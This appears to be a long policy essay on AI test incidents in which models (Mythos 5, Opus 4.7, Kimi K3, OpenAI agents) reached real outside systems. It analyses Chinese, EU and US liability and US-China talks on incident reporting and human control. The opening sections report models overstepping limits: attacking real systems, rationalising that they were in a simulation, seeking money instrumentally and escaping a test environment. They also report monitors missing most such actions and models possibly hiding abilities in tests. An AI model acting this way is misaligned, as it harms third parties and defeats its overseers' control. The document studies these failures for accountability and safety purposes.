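In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions had given the models false information. In September, Anthropic changed its view and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It identified two faults: *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, which means pursuing a task even when this could harm others.

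The clearest example of biased reasoning came from Mythos 5. Early in the test, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026. When outside security scanners installed the package, the model took them for part of the exercise. To find out how ambiguous the evidence had been, researchers showed each result by itself to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

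The researchers also replayed parts of the test with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped this plan, although in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

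Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore needed to check whether it had permission, and training it to recognise real systems would have helped little.

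Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 did try to get money, but only because its plan needed it. This is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent testing organisation, investigate with access to its staff and records. The evidence is also limited because a model's written reasoning can leave things out, and the tools researchers used to examine its internal activity gave only weak indications. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning.

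It did identify one training decision as a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other because staff found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. In a later simulation of these incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, since the simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour.

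### Intrusion under Articles 285 and 286

A Chinese criminal lawyer would start with the computer offences in the Criminal Law, which date from 1997 and were expanded in 2009 and 2015. Applying them here is hypothetical, since no court has ruled on these incidents. It also requires assuming that the developer, the tester and the victims were all in China.

The first paragraph of Article 285 makes it a crime to unlawfully enter a computer system used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science, even if the intruder does nothing further. It probably would not apply here because the known victims were companies, though it was only luck that the models did not enter such a system.

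The second paragraph covers other systems and applies only if the intruder obtains data or takes control and the circumstances are serious. Under a 2011 judicial interpretation, the circumstances are serious if the intruder controls 20 computers or causes losses of 10,000 yuan. The package ran on only 15 systems, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the cost of investigation and repair or on the amount of login data taken.

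It is harder to say who committed the act. A Chinese court cannot try the model, and even Liu Xianquan would presumably class it as weak AI, for which people are responsible. Employees of the developer and the tester started the attack, but they intended it to target a fictional company and did not know that the models could reach anyone else. They therefore lacked intent under Article 14, which requires knowing that one's conduct will harm society. A company can also commit this offence, but only with intent.

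Negligence seems a better description of what the staff did, but under Article 15 it is a crime only where the law specifically provides for it, and Articles 285 and 286 do not. Zhou Guangquan's and Huang Chenchen's theories about what developers should foresee would matter if a model had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, but they make no difference for a careless intrusion that only exposes data. A court could therefore find several people negligent here and would still have to acquit them, whereas after a fatal accident with a driverless car it may be unable to find anyone negligent.

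A separate British test is a harder case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Guangming Daily's *当AI开始"越界"* ("When AI Starts to 'Cross the Line'", 2026) reports that the institute recorded unauthorised behaviour in ten of 122 runs with Anthropic and OpenAI models. A tester who repeated such a test without new precautions would know that an attack on outsiders was possible. A prosecutor could argue that the tester accepted this result, which counts as intent. The tester would reply that he trusted the model to stay within its task, which is only negligence.

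The third paragraph of Article 285 punishes people who supply tools made specifically for intrusion, or who supply any tool knowing that someone will use it for an unlawful intrusion. Frontier's chief executive called Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model", but Moonshot published it as a general-purpose model, so the first part does not apply. The second would require Moonshot to have known a particular user's plans. Frontier's test involved no intrusion into an outside system, so neither company would be liable.

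Article 286 applies when someone causes serious consequences by stopping a system from working, deleting or changing its data, or intentionally spreading destructive programs. In one run Opus 4.7 apparently deleted a user's account, but that might not be enough damage for Article 286 to apply. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published in 2020 as guidance for other courts, Nanjing courts instead applied Article 285 to hackers who had changed data without substantially damaging the system. The Mythos 5 package could count as a destructive program only if it had disrupted the systems that installed it. All of these offences also require intent.

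If the models were people, a court could find that one who honestly believed the target was fake had no intent to harm it, but that one who suspected it was real and carried on may have accepted the harm. The replays suggest that Mythos 5 fits the second case. Opus 4.7 resembles a security consultant who breaks into the wrong company because it has the same name as the client. Such a consultant is careless but probably lacks intent. However, Anthropic's term "recklessness" describes a tendency in a model's behaviour, whereas a court would need proof of a person's state of mind at the time of the act.

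### A crime on the second occasion

Article 286-1, by contrast, applies to a network service provider that neglects its legal duties to keep its network secure and then refuses a regulator's order to correct this. The refusal must also have a serious result, such as a damaging leak of user information.

The four incidents could not meet this requirement, because no regulator had ordered anything beforehand. But if a regulator now told the developer to verify that its tests were isolated, the developer ignored the order, and another model then leaked users' data, prosecutors would have to prove only the neglect, the refusal and the result. They would not have to prove that anyone intended an intrusion.

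It is doubtful whether a testing firm is a "network service provider". A developer that offers a chatbot to the public clearly is one, but its lawyers could argue that a private test on separate computers is not part of that service. This article may be the most useful of the three for preventing a repeated failure, but the legislature would have to clarify whom it covers.

### Who breached which duty

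Administrative law can apply even when no criminal is found. You Yunting, a Chinese intellectual property lawyer, argues in Huxiu's *OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* ("OpenAI's and Other Models Attack One after Another: Who Is Legally Responsible?", 2026) that Chinese law clearly holds the company that operates an AI fully responsible, since an AI cannot hold rights or duties. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to protect and monitor their networks, keep logs and report incidents. Under the reporting rules, operators have at most four hours to report more serious incidents. You Yunting thinks OpenAI broke these duties by lowering its safeguards and waiting ten days after the attack to disclose it, and estimates possible fines of 50,000 to 10 million yuan.

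This is convincing as a reason to hold companies responsible, but parts of the argument are weaker. You Yunting also relies on the 2023 Interim Measures, which exclude development work that offers no service to the public in China. Lowering safeguards is a poor test of fault, because a company cannot measure a dangerous ability while blocking it. The better complaint is that the test was not isolated. And there were two operators, so somebody would still have to divide the blame:

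- **The developer** wrote instructions without limits on targets, did not check the connection and did not watch the tests as they ran. Its command for abandoning a task also failed in one of them.
- **The tester** built the environment and could have found the open connection itself.
- **The public provider**, which here is the developer in another role, seems to have breached nothing. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

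A short reporting deadline also helps little if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic's earliest case went undetected from January to August. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so a company that kept them only that long could lawfully have deleted the evidence by then.

You Yunting contrasts the clarity of Chinese law with the uncertainty of American law, citing lawyers who told TechCrunch that prosecution would be difficult because the main American hacking statute requires knowing, unauthorised access. But criminal liability poses much the same problem in both countries, and victims in either would probably do better to sue for negligence. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Hugging Face's chief executive said that his company would not take legal action for now and that American law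 needed to change.

### Other Chinese reactions

Much of the early Chinese comment came from people other than law professors, and most of it concerned OpenAI. Shao Pengming, who heads a security research institute at Shenzhen Technology University, told Guangming Daily that existing rules cannot identify who is responsible among developers, testers, deployers and users. He was discussing intrusions across borders, which may explain his apparent disagreement with You Yunting. If a foreign model enters a government's systems, that government may not believe it was an accident, and a fine under the developer's domestic law would not settle the dispute.

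Legal Daily's *OpenAI模型失控敲响网络安全警钟* ("OpenAI Model's Loss of Control Sounds a Cybersecurity Alarm", 2026) quotes unnamed experts as saying that the world has no rules to restrain escaping AI agents and that legislation is urgent. If they mean that no law applies, they go too far, because ordinary duties to secure a network and compensate victims already do. But few rules deal specifically with how companies test dangerous models.

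In *AI开始"自己做决定"* ("AI Starts to 'Make Its Own Decisions'", 2026), China's Ministry of State Security warned that users cannot supervise a closed model, which may give no warning, resist interruption and leave no explanation afterwards. Access to the weights does not solve this problem, because Kimi K3, an open model, also got out of its environment. The most informative evidence about the Claude incidents came from records of what the models did, which a company can keep whether or not it publishes the weights.

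The economist Liu Xingliang interpreted the OpenAI incident in a similar way to alignment researchers. In CCTV News's *OpenAI承认其模型失控* ("OpenAI Admits Its Model Lost Control", 2026), he said that it showed a model getting better at doing things, not becoming more conscious.

### The European dispute over research

European lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover a laboratory test of an unreleased model, even if the model attacks someone.

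The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. These models did reach real systems, but Anthropic and Irregular had planned a simulation. A stronger argument against a broad exemption is that some duties begin before release. For example, a developer must notify the European Commission once a model's training passes the computing threshold, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

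Exempting research is reasonable when a failed experiment harms only the laboratory, but much less so when a test can reach other people's computers. The Chinese scholars' 2024 draft also exempts research and has the same weakness. Neither exemption would prevent victims from suing under ordinary law.

### From explanation to duty

Anthropic's assessment explains much of why the models acted as they did, but it does not settle who should compensate the companies they entered. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but this was not an admission of legal liability. Chinese law can impose duties and fines, but a Chinese court would probably find nobody guilty of intrusion. Even if a court had jailed the engineer who left the connection open, Mythos 5 would have reasoned the same way in the next badly isolated test.

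The experiments could, however, help a court or regulator decide what a careful tester should do. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the named targets, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. If three further steps followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A single instruction is therefore a poor precaution in a test that may last more than 30 hours. When researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to abandon its task, it used it in every replay soon after its target disappeared. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when researchers removed that reasoning.

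A regulator could turn these findings into specific orders to verify isolation, provide a working exit and monitor the model's actions separately from its explanations. If Article 286-1 covered testing, a company that disobeyed these orders and then caused a serious leak could be guilty of a crime, even if no one could show what the model believed.

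## What the two sides could agree on across borders

A model that escapes a test in California can reach a server in Shanghai, and neither country's regulators could deal with that alone. Since 2023, governments and scientists have tried to write common rules for dangerous AI, and have produced several declarations, a glossary and a plan for an emergency line between Washington and Beijing.

### Declarations and red lines

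In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that this could happen unintentionally if people failed to align a model with human intent, which is the main concern of alignment research.

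The declaration imposed no duties. It led to further summits and to the International AI Safety Report, but the countries soon stopped signing the same texts. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join its ministerial statement. In February 2025, China signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

Scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. Meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

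- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- repeatedly mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These red lines describe conduct, so a Chinese and an American engineer could apply them without agreeing on what *anquan* means or whether a machine has a will. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" still need definitions. The scientists also did not specify who would be held responsible for a breach, which a Chinese jurist would ask first. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it and on governments to agree on red lines that others can verify. But the scientists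 speak only for themselves, and most of them were already worried about extreme risk.

The two governments made their narrowest and clearest joint statement on AI in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much to agree, since neither government had announced a plan to let a machine make that decision.

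The statement also leaves out the software that informs the decision. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If an AI system had assembled the evidence and reported an attack with 99 per cent confidence, a person would still have made the final decision but might have had no independent reason to doubt the alarm.

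### A glossary for negotiators

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have continued their unofficial dialogue through several changes in relations between the Chinese and U.S. governments. CISS counts 14 rounds since October 2019. The participants do not represent their governments, so they can explore ideas without committing anyone to them.

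Their glossary is useful in diplomacy because each side writes its own definition of a term, so neither has to give way, and negotiators can see a difference before they sign a text that hides it. For example, Li Qiang's definition of "loss of control" covers ordinary software faults, while the International AI Safety Report's is far narrower. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control and each followed its own scholars, Beijing might send hundreds of reports a year and Washington none. American officials would complain about trivial alerts, and Chinese officials would suspect the Americans of hiding something, although both governments had kept their promise.

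Politicians can undo this work quickly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese version says "AI" throughout. Alignment researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so by their definition a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude every incident so far.

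### The government talks of 2026

Presidents Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Officials held the first round in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

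The two governments left the details for later. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?") that the September talks had been short of time. It hoped that the November round would define a "major risk" and settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could try cooperation first because Washington might move slowly.

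On 8 October, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson said to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

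Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's official news agency, mentions Xi's call to keep AI under human control and guard against its security risks, but no military agreement. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so Bessent may well be right. Still, Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to an agreement that only the US side has described.

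Bessent's own wording also varies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions and operations. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but probably not one limited to major actions and operations.

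The talks have produced a list of subjects, an agreement to set up a channel, and a military promise that is unconfirmed and possibly disputed. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

A working channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials could build that habit by sending test messages every month and discussing past incidents, such as the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face.

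### Shanghai and Manchester

China and Britain each have a plan for a larger group of countries. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and the Chinese legislature ratified the founding agreement in November 2026. China presents the organization mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and give them a voice in its governance. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join, The Straits Times reported.

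The organisation could help countries that cannot test models themselves, but it is unlikely to produce rules that bind the United States. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that his government would seek a "Manchester Compact" when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. One advantage of the G20 is that China and the United States are both already members. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could remove any provision it disliked, and the text would not be binding unless governments turned it into law.

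The British list overlaps with four norms that have some support in both Chinese law and alignment research: a person keeps the final decision, incidents are reported, dangerous capabilities are tested before release, and a named person or company is always responsible.

### A person keeps the final decision

Several Chinese texts already contain the norm that people should keep control over decisions involving AI. The 2026 guidelines on agents give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse some decisions made by a machine alone. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI could assist them but never decide a case. The Personal Information Protection Law binds companies, but the guidelines are still policy rather than law, and none of these texts covers military weapons.

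Alignment researchers want human review for a different reason. Developers cannot yet be sure that a system has learned the right goal, so a person should be able to reject a harmful action before the system takes it. This works only if the person has the time and knowledge to judge each action, and a supervisor who must approve 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each.

An inspector could test whether a human supervisor really decides which of an AI agent's requests to approve. If the inspector secretly added 20 harmful requests to the queue and the supervisor approved 15 of them, the company would have human control in its procedures but not in practice. Two governments could agree to run this test on AI agents in banks or power grids and publish the results, but they could hardly let each other run it on a missile command. For weapons, they might describe their procedures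 to each other and hold joint exercises, though these would reveal more about what officers are supposed to do than about what they do in a war.

China and the United States would most likely disagree over which decisions a promise of human control should cover. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China called a weapon unacceptable if it combined several features, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. A weapon with an off-switch would fall outside that description even if nobody ever used the switch. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Both governments could therefore sign a general promise of human control without changing their weapons.

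It would be more useful to list particular decisions that should stay under human control, as the Lima statement did for the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments could add orders to attack the other side's early-warning satellites or to release a self-spreading cyberweapon, because a mistake in either case could start a war before anyone corrected it.

### Incidents are reported

Chinese law already requires reports of cybersecurity incidents, which would give the government some of the information it would need to warn another country. But an accident that stayed inside a laboratory might not count as a network incident.

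The technical argument for sharing reports is that developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's model may appear in another's. OpenAI and Anthropic models both entered outside systems during tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment. If the first company to find this behaviour described it to the others, the others could search their own logs the same week. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's became known.

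The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after Chernobyl, offers a model for the threshold. A state must notify others when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for their safety, but it doesn't have to report every reactor fault. An AI version might require an alert when a model acts without permission on systems outside its developer's control and may reach the other country. This test would exclude the copying attempt inside the imaginary Hangzhou laboratory but cover the Claude package that ran on 15 outside systems, because its developer could not know at first where those systems were.

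Compliance would be harder to check than it is for reactors. Swedish instruments detected the radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. An AI intrusion also leaves traces on the victim's computers, so investigators could compare the alerts a government sent with the attacks that victims discovered. An incident that stayed in a laboratory would leave no comparable evidence elsewhere, so the other side would depend on whistleblowers or on outside auditors with access to the logs.

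Governments would probably argue most about whether an "accident" was really an attack. A country that used AI to break into a rival's network could blame the break-in on an escaped model, and a country that had suffered a real accident might expect nobody to believe it. Fear of blame would discourage reporting. The two sides could reduce this fear by agreeing that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility and that victims keep their right to sue.

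Secrecy is a second difficulty. An escaped model may have used a software flaw that nobody has repaired, and describing the flaw would help the receiving government's own hackers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also prohibited people from giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory therefore could not simply send a full report to its American counterpart. It could instead send an early alert that identifies the model, when it escaped, which addresses it contacted and how a victim could recognise it. The software's maker would receive the technical details and repair the flaw before they were shared further.

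### Dangerous capabilities are tested before release

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), Gilad Abiri, a law professor who teaches in Shenzhen, argues that the two countries' official dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

China's security assessment for public generative AI services gives officials a legal basis to add tests of whether a model can attack networks, help build weapons or evade supervision. Western researchers want such tests before release, mainly because a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them.

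Neither government would accept the other's test results on trust. Small choices about how to run a test can have large effects on the score. A model may solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks with one hour for each, and 62 with a day and better tools. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes compared their methods by testing the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Chinese laboratories could do the same with American and British laboratories, using one Chinese and one American open model. If they got similar scores on these models, each side would have some reason to believe the other's results on models it couldn't examine.

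This would be better at checking competence than at detecting dishonesty. A company might still test a weaker version than the one it released, and a model might recognise the test and hide an ability. Inspectors could deal with the first problem by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released files, but nobody has a reliable solution to the second.

The governments would most likely disagree about what a developer must do after a bad result. If the only duty were to test, a company could discover that its model can shut down a power grid and still release it the next day. Banning the release would make somebody lose their lead in the race, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The governments might first agree that a developer must report a dangerous result to its own regulator and wait a fixed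 period, perhaps 30 days, before release. That would delay companies in both countries equally, although a month matters more to whichever company is behind.

The tests would also have to exclude political content. An American government could help measure whether a model can write a working computer virus, but not whether it upholds core socialist values.

### Somebody is always responsible

Chinese regulations already place duties on companies, and official ethical norms from 2021 make people ultimately responsible for AI. This norm would therefore be the easiest of the four for China to accept.

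Alignment research supports holding people legally responsible for AI agents. If an agent has learned the wrong goal, only people can retrain it, limit its access or switch it off, so the law should give someone a reason to act. Victims must also be able to find that person. Western researchers have proposed digital identifiers for agents, which would work like number plates. If an agent contacted a hospital's computer, the hospital could learn which company operated the agent and how to have it stopped.

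Regulators could check a system of identifiers for AI agents by choosing 50 agents at random and asking each country to name the operators within a day. Criminals would remove or forge the identifiers, as they do with number plates, but banks and cloud companies could refuse agents without valid ones.

The main dispute would be over who is responsible when an open model causes harm. Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a model, a firm in Texas removes its safeguards, and an agent built on the modified model breaks into a hospital's computers in Manchester. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, and China would probably want the firm in Texas held responsible. The American government, which calls some Chinese models dangerous, might blame the company in Hangzhou.

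A sensible division would make the operator responsible first, since it chose the task and could stop the agent. The firm that removed the safeguards would be liable for doing so. The original developer would be liable if it had published the model while concealing test results that showed the danger. A victim would rarely have nobody to sue, but courts abroad might not enforce the judgment. China and the United States also have no extradition treaty, so identifying a guilty person would not necessarily bring that person to trial.

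### Reasons the talks could fail

The two governments are discussing safety while each tries to limit what the other can build. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes chips and export controls as disputes that remain unresolved despite the friendly meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new restrictions could test the limits of the truce between the two countries.

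Chip controls also affect what inspectors could check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could look for undeclared projects by counting chips and monitoring large data centres. But China would have to tell them how many restricted chips it has and where they are, and American officials could use that information to find smugglers and tighten the controls. Beijing is unlikely to provide it unless an agreement prevents that use, and Washington is unlikely to promise to ignore evidence of smuggling. Agreements that rely on tests of finished models, or on traces of incidents, avoid this problem.

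Accusations of copying also make joint testing harder. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. China called the accusations groundless. An American laboratory that believes them will hesitate to show Chinese testers how its best model solves a problem, since the answers could be used to train a competing model. Testers could share the tasks and scores and keep the model's full answers private.

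Each government also describes the other's models as the threat. Bessent says an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. These fears could support a norm on testing, because each side wants to know what the other's models can do, but they also give each side a reason to conceal its own models' abilities. Companies are sometimes more practical than their governments. Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

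Calls to slow AI down meet suspicion in China. When Anthropic made one in September, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked it as a "Cold War" tactic. The suspicion is understandable, since a pause would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, and Anthropic is an American company with a leading model. American officials say they want to keep that lead. But *Global Times* didn't address Anthropic's argument about the danger, part of which also appears in China's own framework. None of the four norms requires a general pause, so negotiators could discuss them without resolving this dispute.

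The double meaning of *anquan* could cause trouble even after an agreement. If the Chinese text of the incident channel referred to *anquan* incidents, Beijing could use the channel to complain that an American chatbot had spread forbidden political views. Washington would refuse to act on the complaint and might begin to ignore the channel. The drafters could avoid this by listing the events it covers, such as an unauthorised intrusion or an attempt to copy weights to an outside server, and by stating that it does not cover political opinions. Each country would keep its own rules on content. The agreement would not help people who object to Chinese censorship, but it would not oblige any other country to help enforce that censorship.

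### Shared words and different aims

Sceptics think agreement on words such as "human control" is mostly an illusion. Alex Colville made this objection to the safety pledge Chinese companies signed in 2024, and it also applies to diplomacy. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he may mean control by the Communist Party. An American official may mean control by a commander, and an engineer may mean a working off-switch. If all three approve the same sentence, they learn little about what the others will do.

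Defenders of such texts reply that governments rarely agree for the same reasons and often don't need to. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights before the Universal Declaration of 1948, provided nobody asked them why. Similarly, a government that fears rebellion and one that fears lawsuits could both want to know within a day that a model has escaped.

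The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 shows when an agreement between rivals works. The United States and the Soviet Union told their ships to stop simulating attacks on each other and to signal their manoeuvres. Dangerous encounters became less common, even though the two navies still had opposite aims and continued to follow each other around the oceans. A captain could see at once whether the other ship was obeying, and officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

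The Biological Weapons Convention banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

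The sceptics are therefore right to doubt a general promise of human control, because neither side could see the other break it. Their doubts are less convincing when applied to an alert that a victim can check against its own logs, or a test that two laboratories can run on the same model. American and Chinese officials could start with such alerts and tests, and meet every year to review cases where one side thought the other should have alerted it.
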